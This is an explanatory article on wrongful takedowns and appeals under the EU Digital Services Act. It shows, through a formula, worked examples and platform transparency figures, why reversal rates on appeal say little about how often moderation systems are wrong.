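# Wrongful takedowns and appeals in platform moderation: what reversals by human review say about the quality of the system

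## What happens when a platform removes a post, and how can the decision be reversed?

Content moderation means finding posts and accounts that break the law or a platform's own rules, and acting against them. Social networks, video sites, app stores and online marketplaces all do it. The largest rely mainly on software because they receive far more material than people could review. Both the software and human moderators make mistakes, so most large platforms let users appeal. In the European Union, users have a legal right to appeal under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. The DSA also requires platforms to publish figures on how they moderate.

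The European Commission's press release *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (17 February 2026) reports that users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint channels in the first two years of the Digital Services Act (DSA). The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The Commission presented this total as an achievement of the law. A German news report, heise online's *50 million times right*, says the Commission sees the total as proof that an era of uncontrolled platform arbitrariness is ending. According to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge*, the figures support the Commission's argument, made in reply to American critics, that the DSA is not a censorship tool.

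The same number also includes almost 50 million decisions that platforms themselves withdrew after a user objected. A large total might mean that the appeal system works well, that the first decisions were poor, or both. Electron Libre, a French outlet, read the same release as a sign that automatic moderation has become stricter since the law came into force. The Commission did not say how many decisions the platforms made in total, so the release is not enough to settle the question. What reversals reveal about the quality of the system depends first on how a removal comes about and who reviews it.

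### From upload to removal

Suppose a history teacher posts a photograph of a 1930s propaganda poster, with a caption explaining how the poster influenced its audience. The platform forbids praise of extremist movements but allows educational use.

The platform's software may first compare the photograph with a store of images that reviewers have already judged to break the rules. It reduces each stored image and each new upload to a short string of numbers, or fingerprint, and treats the upload as a copy if its fingerprint is identical or nearly identical to a stored one. This works well for material that is unacceptable wherever it appears, such as images of child abuse, but badly for the teacher's photograph, because the fingerprint doesn't include the caption. If a reviewer once added the poster to the store because an extremist group was circulating it, the software also removes every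 later copy.

For new material, the platform uses a classifier, a program that has learned from past decisions to score each post for how likely it is to break a given rule. The platform then sets thresholds for acting on the scores. It might remove everything above 0.95 out of 1, send posts between 0.70 and 0.95 to a human reviewer and leave the rest alone. Lowering the removal threshold to 0.90 would catch more posts that break the rule but also take down more that do not.

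Other users may also report the post. Article 16 of the DSA requires platforms to accept notices of illegal content from anyone, and Article 22 gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise. Platforms may process these notices automatically, as long as they tell the sender.

Say the classifier gives the teacher's post 0.96. The software takes the post down within seconds, and no person has seen it.

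### The notice, and what else a platform can restrict

The teacher now gets a statement of reasons. Article 17 requires it to name the restriction, the facts behind it, the rule or law at issue, any use of automated tools and the ways to contest the decision. Husovec (2024) points out in *Fair Moderation Process*, a legal commentary on the DSA, that the article does not prohibit software from writing the statement, and he expects larger platforms to rely on software more. Platforms owe no statement for deceptive bulk advertising, for removals that carry out certain official orders, or where they have no contact details for the user.

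Removing a post is one of several restrictions a platform can impose. It can also leave the post up but reduce its reach by ranking it lower or hiding it from other users, which people often call shadow banning. It can stop the user from earning income from the post, and it can suspend or close the whole account. Article 17 and the right to appeal cover all of these. In Husovec's reading, Article 17 does not cover a warning label on a post that is otherwise unchanged. On this reading, it also does not cover a general change to the ranking system, such as showing everyone less violent content, even though a particular user may lose most of their audience as a result.

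The Commission's total of 165 million counts appealed decisions without separating removals, demotions and account closures. The law also lets people appeal when a platform rejects their report and leaves a post up, so some of the reversals may have taken posts down.

Many platforms also record a strike against an account for each removal and respond to repeated strikes with longer suspensions and finally closure. The DSA requires suspension only for users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and only after a warning (Council of the EU, 2022, Article 23). Platforms must judge each case separately and weigh the number of such posts, their share of everything the user has posted, their gravity and, where possible, the user's intention. A strike count leaves out most of these factors. If the teacher's photograph was removed by mistake, the strike was also a mistake, and a couple more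 like it could lead the platform to close her account.

### The appeal

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives a user whose post is removed at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge, and obliges the platform to reverse the decision if it turns out to be unfounded. Husovec concludes that because the platform must be able to restore the post, it can only hide it at first and has to keep a copy until the time for appeals runs out.

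The appeal is also the first step at which the DSA requires human involvement. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not reach it solely by automated means. The term "supervise" is loose enough to allow software to sort the complaints or propose an outcome that an employee then approves.

Meta's *Appealed content*, a page last updated in November 2022, describes how appeals work on Facebook and Instagram. The user receives a notice and can ask for another review, during which the post stays hidden. If the second reviewer agrees with the removal, the post stays down. If not, another reviewer decides. A post is therefore restored only if two reviews in a row go against the removal. Meta uses both human reviewers and technology for these reviews, and warns that it may not review everything in busy periods. It offers no appeal for the most dangerous categories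 of content, such as child exploitation imagery.

Until now, the second reviewer at Meta has had little more information than the first. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), the Commission found in a preliminary assessment in October 2025 that users could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence. On 30 November 2026, it made binding Meta's commitments to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. Meta has four months to do so.

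Under Article 23, platforms must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, after first warning them.

### Outside the platform

If the appeal fails, the teacher can turn to an out-of-court dispute body, an independent organisation that a national regulator has certified to review platforms' decisions. Article 21 lets her choose the body and requires the platform to take part in good faith. She can also skip the internal appeal. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) counted eleven certified bodies in September 2026, all free to users, with the platform paying regardless of who wins. Husovec had expected most of these bodies to charge users a fee, which would have steered people towards the free internal appeal first.

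The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases. Its decision does not bind the platform. The Commission's first draft of the law would have made such decisions binding, but several member states, Finland in particular, objected that this might impede access to a judge. Husovec describes the result as "systemically but not individually binding", meaning that a platform can ignore one decision but is no longer acting in good faith if it routinely ignores them without justification. Other commentators read the duty more narrowly, as only a duty to take part.

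These bodies handle very few cases compared with internal appeals. The Commission reports just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and the platform lost about half of those that closed.

The final option is to go to court, which the DSA leaves open at any stage. National law determines whether the teacher has a claim, and the cost and formality of a lawsuit make one over a single photograph unlikely.

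### What platforms must report

The public learns about removals and appeals mainly from transparency reports. Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish one at least once a year, giving the number of complaints, the decisions on them, the number of reversals and indicators of how accurate the automated tools are. Article 24 also requires platforms to report out-of-court disputes and their outcomes, and to send their statements of reasons to a public database. Article 42 requires very large platforms to report every six months and include more detail, such as the staff they assign to each language. A platform counts as very large if about a tenth of the EU's population or more uses it each month. The law professor Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that Reddit and Roblox joined this group in August 2026.

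For two years each company reported in its own format. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) announced the first reports under a common template on 2 March, two weeks after the Commission published its total of 165 million. That total therefore probably combines figures that platforms compiled in different ways.

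### The basic measures

A removal is wrongful if the content broke neither the platform's rules nor the law. On a hypothetical platform, 12,000 posts break the rules in one month. The platform removes 10,000 posts, of which 9,000 broke the rules and 1,000 did not. Users appeal 500 of the removals, and the platform reverses 150.

| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | correct removals by all removals (9,000 / 10,000) | 90% |
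| Recall | correct removals by all rule-breaking posts (9,000 / 12,000) | 75% |
| Appeal rate | appeals by removals (500 / 10,000) | 5% |
| Reversal rate | reversals by appeals (150 / 500) | 30% |
| Reversal share | reversals by all removals (150 / 10,000) | 1.5% |

The Commission's 30% is a reversal rate. A platform can work out the last three measures from its own records, but precision and recall require someone to judge posts afresh, including posts that nobody removed. Meta warns against directly comparing the number of appeals in a quarter with the number of posts restored, because it counts appeals in the quarter when users submit them, and some of the posts it restores were appealed in the previous quarter. Meta published no appeal figures for accounts in the enforcement report that the 2022 page describes.

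*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on what platforms can infer from their own records, counts a reversal against the first decision only if the second reviewer had the same evidence, context and version of the rules, and applied the same standard. This excludes platforms that restore posts whenever they are in doubt, as well as reversals that rest on new evidence. The exclusion of new evidence may soon matter at Meta. If the teacher attaches her lesson plan and gets the photograph back, she had lost a post that broke no rule, but the reversal would not show that anyone misjudged what was on the screen.

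A removal can be wrong because the post broke none of the platform's rules. It can also be unlawful, for instance because the platform failed to give due regard to the user's freedom of expression, as Article 14 requires. Or it can be unjust because the platform correctly applied a bad rule. If the platform banned every image of an extremist symbol, whatever the caption, removing the teacher's photograph would follow the rules but be doubtful in law, and many people would still call it unjust.

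Published figures use the first sense, because platforms check their removals against their own rules. By the Commission's count, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, and reports of illegal content accounted for very few. The out-of-court bodies also start from the platform's policies, and Husovec observes that a platform could rewrite those policies even if the bodies' decisions were binding. A platform can therefore raise its precision by writing a broader rule, without removing fewer posts.

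## What does a reversal rate say about how often the system is wrong?

The European Commission presents its 30% reversal rate as good news because users appeal and platforms reverse their decisions. Others conclude from similar rates that the first decisions must be poor. People also disagree about whether low rates are good or bad news.

In August 2025 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier wrote that users had challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta in the second half of 2024 and had won 35% of the time. He called this "the opposite of censorship". *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, endorses his argument and then infers from the 35% that automated systems systematically remove too much. It also mistakes the figure for the share of all the platforms' decisions that were reversed, when it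 covers only the appealed ones. The article reports that the platforms made hundreds of millions of decisions in that period, so the 5.6 million reversals were less than 3% of the total.

Outside reviewers usually count a high reversal rate against the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court dispute body, overturned 74% of the decisions whose content it could review in the year to September 2026, up from 59% in its previous report (*Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026). The 74% includes both wrongful removals and abusive posts that platforms had wrongly left up. It covers hardly any removals by Google, because the Centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two.

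Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review some of its decisions, drew a similar conclusion from a smaller number. Law Society Gazette's *Meta's 'high error rate' concerns oversight body* reports that the board shortlisted 130 cases and that Meta admitted its original decision was wrong in 51 of them. The board called this a high error rate and questioned both Meta's accuracy and its appeals process. But the board chose the cases, and a panel that looks for difficult or troubling decisions will probably find more mistakes than one that picks them at random.

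A low reversal rate is sometimes taken as a sign that a system is accurate. In 2019 Fox News reported that Facebook "usually gets the call right" on graphic violence, because it had restored only 23,900 posts after 171,000 appeals. But Facebook had restored another 45,900 posts, almost twice as many, after finding the mistakes itself.

YouTube made a similar case in November 2025, when creators were complaining about closed channels. It re-examined hundreds of cases from social media, upheld its decision in the vast majority and found no bugs, according to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*. The creators had another explanation for the low number of reversals. They had received rejections within minutes of appealing and doubted that anyone had read the appeals. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored*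 describes channels that were restored only after their owners had attracted attention on X, and in a few cases YouTube admitted a mistake.

In 2020, Matt Koval, then YouTube's liaison with creators, commented on the company's reversal rate of 22% (24,000 videos reinstated after 109,000 appeals). Tubefilter (2020) quotes him as saying that a very high rate would suggest many errors in the first decisions, and that a much lower one would suggest YouTube never corrected its mistakes. By this reasoning, a middling rate is always reassuring. His only basis for judging what rate is middling was that Reddit (19.2%) and Facebook (24.2%) had similar rates. That comparison doesn't help if all three companies make the same mistakes.

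### What goes into the rate

Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that compiles the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a "self-graded error rate". The rates in his table run from 9.6% at YouTube through 46.2% at TikTok to 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN. If these were error rates, SHEIN would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. To see why they are not, it helps to write down everything that affects the rate:

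- e is the share of removals that were wrongful.
- a_w is the probability that a user appeals a wrongful removal.
- a_r is the probability that a user appeals a rightful removal.
- s is the probability that the second review reverses a wrongful removal, once the user has appealed.
- f is the probability that the second review reverses a rightful removal, once the user has appealed.

Take one removal at random. The chance that it was wrongful and that the user appealed is e·a_w. The chance that it was rightful and that the user appealed anyway is (1−e)·a_r. Adding the two gives the appeal rate. The second review then reverses a share s of the appealed wrongful removals and a share f of the appealed rightful ones, so the reversal share is

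e·a_w·s + (1−e)·a_r·f

and the reversal rate is this quantity divided by the appeal rate:

[e·a_w·s + (1−e)·a_r·f] / [e·a_w + (1−e)·a_r]

A platform that publishes its removals, appeals and reversals gives the public two independent ratios, since the third can be calculated from the other two. These ratios depend on five unknowns, so without further information, many different error rates fit the same figures.

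The simplest case is a second review that never errs, so that s = 1 and f = 0. The reversal rate is then the share of appeals that deserved to succeed. In terms of odds, the formula reduces to

odds of reversal = [e/(1−e)] × [a_w/a_r]

The reversal rate therefore equals the error rate only if people appeal wrongful and rightful removals equally often, and there is little reason to expect that they do. *User Appeals*, part of a curriculum from TSPA, the professional association for people who work in moderation, says that appeals lean heavily towards decisions that users care about and think are mistakes. If users are mostly right about which decisions are mistakes, the reversal rate overstates the error rate, perhaps many times over. SHEIN's 93.5% reversal rate could occur with an error rate of 20% if wronged sellers appealed about 58 times as often as the others.

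A reversal rate can also understate how often the system is wrong. Suppose that 20% of removals are wrongful, that ordinary users appeal only 2% of these, and that spammers and other rule-breakers appeal 10% of the rightful removals. The reversal rate is then under 5%, even if the second review makes no mistakes. Frequent appeals by rule-breakers may contribute to YouTube's low reversal rate. In Maynard's data, YouTube suspended users for manifestly unfounded complaints about 1.5 million times in half a year, far more than any other platform. However, YouTube itself decided which complaints were unfounded.

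At the other extreme, the second review cannot tell wrongful removals from rightful ones. In that case s equals f, and the reversal rate equals both, whatever the error rate. Reviewers who tossed a coin, for example, would reverse half of all appeals on any platform, however accurate its removals were.

### Two platforms with the same figures

Two imaginary platforms, A and B, each report 1,000,000 removals, 40,000 appeals and 12,000 reversals. Both have a perfect second review.

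| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of wrongful removals that users appealed | 60% | 6% |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Appeals against rightful removals | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Reversals | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Appeal rate | 4% | 4% |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |
| Reversal share | 1.2% | 1.2% |
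| Precision | 98% | 80% |
| Wrongful removals that stand | 8,000 | 188,000 |

Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes as Platform A, but nobody could tell from the published figures. Appeal rates for rightful removals are similar, at 2.9% on A and 3.5% on B. The difference in mistakes is hidden because wronged users appealed much less often on B, perhaps because the appeal form is behind several menus or because B mostly removes short comments that their writers hardly miss.

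Suppose the second review at Platform A gets worse and recognises only half of the wrongful removals that reach it (s = 0.5). Reversals fall from 12,000 to 6,000, and the reversal rate falls from 30% to 15%. The first decisions are just as accurate as before, but 14,000 users now go without a remedy instead of 8,000. Anyone who reads a low rate as accuracy would wrongly conclude that the platform had improved. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* points out more generally that granting fewer appeals lowers the number of reversals without correcting any wrongful removals, so a fall always needs an explanation.

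Mistakes in the user's favour can hide the deterioration. If the weaker second review at Platform A also restores 6,000 of the 28,000 posts that did break the rules (f of about 21%), the platform is back at 12,000 reversals and a rate of 30%, but half of those reversals are now errors.

The mix of removals can also change the error rate without changing the reversal rate. Suppose Platform A goes back to its perfect second review and removes another million posts, all spam, and no spammer appeals. Its error rate falls from 2% to 1%, while its reversal rate stays at 30%. This case is plausible, since spam accounted for 52% of the videos that YouTube removed in the quarter Koval was discussing.

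Following one platform over time is a more careful way to use the figures. Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, does this for Meta's measures against nudity and sexual content in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. In late 2024 these measures roughly doubled within a quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy takes this as a sign that at least some of the additional measures were unjustified.

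Davy may well be right, but his inference assumes that the other quantities stayed constant, and at least one of them probably changed. Measures doubled and appeals did not, so the appeal rate must have halved. If wronged users appeal more often than others, and both groups had kept appealing at the same rates, a lower overall appeal rate would mean fewer wrongful decisions, not more. So either people's willingness to appeal changed or the mix of content did. A more generous second review would also have raised the number of successful appeals. Davy himself says only "some", because willingness to appeal varies so much between people and groups.

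Meta's reversal rate may soon rise even if its first decisions don't improve, because its reviewers should recognise more wrongful removals once users can attach evidence to their appeals.

The published counts also don't fit the formula's assumption that every reversal results from an appeal against a removal. Meta's *Restored content* (2022) explains that one successful appeal can bring back every copy of a post, including copies whose owners never appealed, so dividing restored posts by appeals could give more than 100%. Meta also restores posts whose links it once judged malicious and later finds harmless, and those removals may not have been mistakes at the time. The company warns against treating either restorations or appeals as a measure of its errors. Davy notes that independent experts, in a 2019 report that Facebook commissioned, wanted the company to publish reversal rates, but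 not as the only public measure of accuracy.

### When only some cases get a check

Medical researchers met the same problem decades ago. Doctors use a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) to help find prostate cancer, and a biopsy to settle whether the cancer is there. As *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes, doctors recommend the biopsy only to men whose PSA exceeds a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. This is called verification bias, which arises when the people who get the decisive check differ from those who do not. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, when only positive cases get the check, the test appears to catch a larger share of the sick than it does, because nobody finds the ones it missed.

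*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a correction that Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983. It takes the patients who had the check, works out what proportion of those with a given test result were ill, and applies that proportion to the unchecked patients with the same result. This works if chance decides who gets the check among patients with the same recorded result. It fails badly on moderation data. For Platform A, it would apply the 30% from the appealed removals to all 1,000,000 and estimate 300,000 wrongful removals, when the true number is 20,000. For Platform B, it would also estimate 300,000, when the true number is 200,000. Sorting the removals by language, rule and classifier score would help a little, but users would still know what they meant by the post and whether they thought it was allowed, which the platform's records do not contain.

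A related problem arises when a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017, a label being the recorded outcome that a model learns from. Their example was bail, where the court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the observed cases learns what is true of the people a human selected, which may be very different from what is true of everybody. In moderation, the platform learns whether a removal was wrong mainly when the user complains, so its labels mostly describe contested removals.

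The researchers in the bail study could partly avoid this problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that courts assign judges to cases more or less at random, and that some judges are more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore take the people whom lenient judges had released, see which of them an algorithm would have detained, and compare the results with those of stricter judges. Appeals don't allow this comparison, because each user decides only whether to appeal the removal of their own post, and who feels wronged is not random.

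Without further assumptions, appeal figures give only a range for the error rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only upper and lower limits when the person selecting cases has seen more than the records contain. To get a single value, it has to assume that selection is random among cases with the same recorded features and that every kind of case has some chance of being selected. Koval's figures show how wide the range can be. YouTube removed 5.9 million videos in that quarter. If its second review made no mistakes, 24,000 of these removals were wrongful and 85,000 were rightful. The other 5.8 million are unknown, so the error rate could be anywhere between 0.4% and 98.6%. The upper end is implausible because so much of the material was spam, but that information doesn't come from the appeal figures.

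### Why the overlap of two checks does not help

Biologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching 100, marking them and putting them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish they catch are marked, then about a fifth of all the fish are marked, so the lake holds about 500. Statisticians have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many births and deaths go unregistered. For wrongful removals, one catch would be the errors that users expose through appeals, and the other would be the errors that reviewers find when they recheck a sample of removals.

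The method assumes that the two catches are independent and that every fish is equally easy to catch. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* points out that wrongful removals violate both assumptions, because an obvious mistake is more likely both to provoke an appeal and to strike a reviewer as wrong.

Suppose that half of Platform A's 20,000 wrongful removals are blatant and half are subtle. Users appeal 90% of the blatant ones and 30% of the subtle ones, which gives the 12,000 appeals in the table. The platform then rechecks 100,000 random removals, which include 1,000 blatant and 1,000 subtle mistakes. Reviewers also recognise 90% of the blatant mistakes and 30% of the subtle ones, 1,200 in total. Users had already appealed 900 of these, or three quarters. Dividing the 12,000 appeals by this share gives an estimate of 16,000 wrongful removals, a fifth too low. The estimate would also leave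 out mistakes that users accept and reviewers repeat because both misunderstand the rule in the same way.

The size of the bias depends on how strongly appeals and recheck findings are correlated, which the platform does not know. The overlap between them is also often tiny, so chance can change the estimate a lot. If 1% of removals are wrongful and users appeal 5% of those, a recheck of 2,000 removals will find about 20 mistakes, of which about one was appealed. If chance produces two instead, the estimate halves, and if it produces none, there is no estimate. If reviewers could judge a random sample without error, the platform would not need this method, because it could calculate the error rate directly from the sample.

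## How many removals are appealed, and who stays silent?

Most people whose posts or accounts a platform removes never appeal. The reversal rate depends heavily on who appeals, but platforms publish nothing about the people who don't. They do publish counts of removals, appeals and reversals, and some list these by the rule the user supposedly broke. Differences between rules give some idea of who doesn't appeal.

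### Facebook's figures, rule by rule

Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of "organic" content in the EU from January to June 2025, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Organic content means ordinary posts, photos and comments, not advertisements or Marketplace listings. Users filed 2.25 million appeals against such removals, and Facebook restored 786,034 items after an appeal.

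| Rule | Removals | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Reversal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 13.7% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 23.0% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Others' intellectual property | 1,204,943 | 9.2% | 21% | 1.9% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21.4% | 12% | 2.5% |
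| Fraud and deception | 592,544 | 23.8% | 54% | 12.8% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 377,837 | 14.7% | 46% | 6.8% |
| All organic content, including other rules | 23,800,120 | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Facebook reversed 2.5% of all removals under each of its cybersecurity and hateful conduct rules. Users appealed few of the cybersecurity removals and won almost every time, while they appealed about a fifth of the hateful conduct removals and mostly lost. The reversal rate on appeal was therefore eight times higher for cybersecurity, which makes those decisions look worse if they are judged by that rate alone.

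Neither figure shows how often Facebook wrongly removed content under its cybersecurity rule, because 1.54 million of those removals were never appealed. Nearly all of them may have affected people who knowingly spread malicious links, or many may have affected ordinary users who had shared a harmless link and didn't care enough to object. If one in ten of these unappealed removals was wrongful, Facebook made about 154,000 mistakes there, four times as many as it corrected. With hateful conduct, many of the people who appeal probably disagree with the rule itself, and a reviewer who applies the same rule will reject their appeals.

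The percentages are also inexact because some appeals and restorations relate to earlier periods. An appeal from January 2025 may be about a post that Facebook removed the previous summer. If removals under one rule suddenly rise, the appeal rate for that rule will look too low for a while. One successful appeal can also bring back many copies of the same item, so the 94% may overstate the proportion of users who won their appeals.

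Spam makes up almost half of the removals. Without it, the appeal rate for organic content rises from 9.5% to 14.5%.

Account closures show the same pattern on a larger scale. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in those six months, received 3.8 million appeals (3.5%) and restored 861,537 accounts, which is 23% of the appeals and 0.8% of the closures. But 98% of the closures fall under "account integrity", which includes fake accounts, and someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each closure. For the other 2.4 million closures, Facebook received 40 appeals per 100 closures and restored about one account in eight, compared with 0.8% overall.

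People tend to appeal less often when they lose less. Facebook removed 10.1 million listings from Marketplace, its section for buying and selling. Sellers appealed 1.4% of these removals and won 8% of the appeals. Facebook also demoted 9 million posts that fact-checkers had disputed, which reduced their reach. Users appealed 2.3% of these demotions and won 4.5% of the appeals. But they appealed 17% of demotions for nudity, a higher rate than for removals under the nudity rule, and won more than half of those appeals.

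All these figures cover people who appealed a restriction on their own content or account. People also appealed 1.94 million times after Facebook rejected their reports of organic content, and Facebook then took the content down in 9.8% of those cases. Adding these appeals to those against removals would lower the reversal rate for organic content from 35% to 23%. A platform-wide reversal rate may or may not include appeals over rejected reports.

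### Comparing services

Maynard calculates a reversal rate of 39% (17.7 million of 45.3 million appeals) from the first reports in the common EU format, which cover July to December 2025. The European Commission put the rate at 30% for the law's first two years. Maynard's rate excludes Google Search, which reported 17.8 million appeals but not their outcomes.

A second compilation, *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), covers eight social networks. It comes from Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, a unit of the Danish ministry responsible for digital affairs. The last column of the table below divides the appeals by the number of restrictions each platform reported imposing on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. The restriction counts come from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) and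 include demotions and account closures as well as removed posts.

| Service | Appeals | Reversed, of all appeals | Reversed, of appeals decided | Appeals per 100 restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 151,000 | 69% | 71% | 3.8 |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% | 46% | 6.0 |
| Instagram | 8.7 million | 40% | 40% | 15.5 |
| Facebook | 6.6 million | 30% | 30% | 3.9 |
| Pinterest | 339,000 | 28% | 29% | 0.2 |
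| YouTube, without advertising | 409,000 | 27% | 29% | 1.4 |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 12% | 12% | 0.7 |
| X | 645,000 | 6% | 20% | 3.1 |

The two compilations agree almost exactly on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat. They differ slightly on LinkedIn because Maynard leaves out appeals that LinkedIn had not decided. This choice matters much more for X, which reached no decision on 71% of its appeals. X comes last if those appeals count as failures, and ahead of Snapchat if they don't.

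Maynard's 9.6% for YouTube is based on 7 million appeals, whereas the Danish count gives 27%, based on about 409,000. Advertising almost certainly explains the difference, because YouTube files its advertising data separately and Maynard adds the parts together where a platform gives no total. The 9.6% is therefore mainly a rate for advertisers, and we can learn little from it about people who upload videos.

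Even the 27% covers more than removals. From January to June 2025, YouTube reversed its original decision in 56% of the appeals it ruled on outside advertising, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). Google says most of these reversals lifted limits on earning money from a video. It encourages creators to appeal such limits if they think its systems made a mistake, so it expects many reversals. The fall from 56% to 29% within half a year might be due to better first decisions, fewer appeals over money or a different way of counting under the new format. Google warns that comparing consecutive reports may not show real improvement.

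Like SHEIN, Google Shopping and Amazon have very high reversal rates, which Maynard puts at 90.3% and 67.1%. Such a rate can describe a very small part of the system. Google reports that in the first half of 2025, sellers in the EU appealed fewer than 0.07% of the automated restrictions on Google Shopping. They won 71% of the appeals that Google closed, and in total Google overturned fewer than 0.05% of the restrictions. Some shops may reverse most appeals because sellers send in documents that the first check never had. Google says that it reverses decisions because of new information as well as after reviewing the content again. If the seller has since fixed the listing, Google records the case as "decision omitted", so those cases don't inflate its rate.

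Appeal rates are harder to compare than reversal rates because the number of restrictions is in doubt. Trujillo and colleagues compared the eight networks' own reports with the EU's public database and found faults in every network's data. TikTok reported 258.7 million restrictions on its own initiative but sent only 169.2 million to the database. Its appeal rate is 6% by the first count and 9% by the second. YouTube reported 30 million restrictions outside advertising but sent 170,000 to the database. By the database count, it received more than twice as many appeals as it imposed restrictions. These discrepancies make the volume of moderation decisions hard to compare across platforms, although the European Commission, in announcing the new reports, said people could now do this easily.

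Facebook and Instagram do best on this test, with counts within about 7% of each other. Instagram users appealed about four times as often as Facebook users, even though the same company writes the rules for both platforms and they share reviewers. Part of the difference arises because Facebook's total includes more account closures, which its users rarely appeal.

### The 1.5 million suspensions at YouTube

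Platforms reported 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" appeals from July to December 2025, of which YouTube issued 1.52 million. Maynard takes the total to mean that platforms suspended huge numbers of people for junk appeals.

Google's earlier report suggests another reading of the 1.52 million figure. For January to June 2025, Google stated that YouTube does not restrict users' ability to appeal, so it had no suspended users to report. The only figure it gave, 114,362, was for advertising on YouTube and counted appeals rather than people. The 1.52 million is probably the same measure for the next half-year, which would make it a count of advertisers' appeals that Google declined to process. If so, it can't explain why uploaders win or lose, and it is poor evidence that ordinary users abuse the right to appeal.

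The number still rose thirteenfold in half a year. Either advertisers began to file far more hopeless appeals or Google began to apply a stricter standard, and the published counts don't show which.

Removals have stayed high in 2026. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of the year, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. *Instagram reaches 297 million EU users against Facebook’s 264 million* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Meta cut its EU moderation staff from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900.

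### Why people do not appeal

A low number of appeals may mean that users accept the decisions. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati points out that it may equally mean that users don't realise the platform has restricted their content, or that an unclear process puts them off.

Some users never get a notice because the platform has no contact details for them. Others get one after they have stopped caring about the content. At Pinterest, half of the restrictions in the EU database came at least 372 days after the user created the content. Pinterest also has the lowest appeal rate in the table, about one appeal for every 500 restrictions. The age of the content probably doesn't fully explain this, since more than half of Pinterest's restrictions only limit who can see an image, which users may not notice.

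A user who does read the notice may not understand what to argue. Earlier research reviewed in *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) found that many users did not know what to say in an appeal or what would persuade a moderator, that most appeal systems gave them no space to explain themselves, and that some described the experience as "speaking into a void". Ireland's media regulator passed dozens of similar user complaints to the Commission in the investigation that led Meta to promise a text box and file uploads, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied breaking the law.

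People who do appeal may also be confused about the process. The blogging network Tumblr received 161 appeals in the first half of 2025 from people who disagreed with its handling of their reports. *Report Appeals*, published by Tumblr's parent company, Automattic, lists 159 of them as invalid, two as rejected and none as approved. With 99% of the appeals invalid, many of these people had probably misunderstood what the form was for.

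Some removals can't be appealed. Meta's general help pages, for example, exempt child exploitation imagery from appeals. In the EU, though, Facebook received 55,618 appeals under its rule on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity, and the number of restorations was 46% of the number of appeals. That rule is broader than the imagery Meta exempts, and might cover a family photograph of a child in the bath. These removals carry a terrible accusation, and users who could contest them often won. If a platform allows no appeals for a category, its reversal figures for that category will be zero however many mistakes it makes.

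Some removals also aren't worth the effort of an appeal. Getting a two-line comment restored gains its author little, and a seller who loses a listing can often just post it again. An appeal can also carry some risk. In the first half of 2025, Google Shopping suspended 40,355 users for repeatedly filing unfounded appeals, and Google closes suspended users' requests without assessing them. This may deter some sellers who have good cases but have lost before. People with several strikes may also prefer not to draw attention to their accounts, though platforms' counts can't show how many do.

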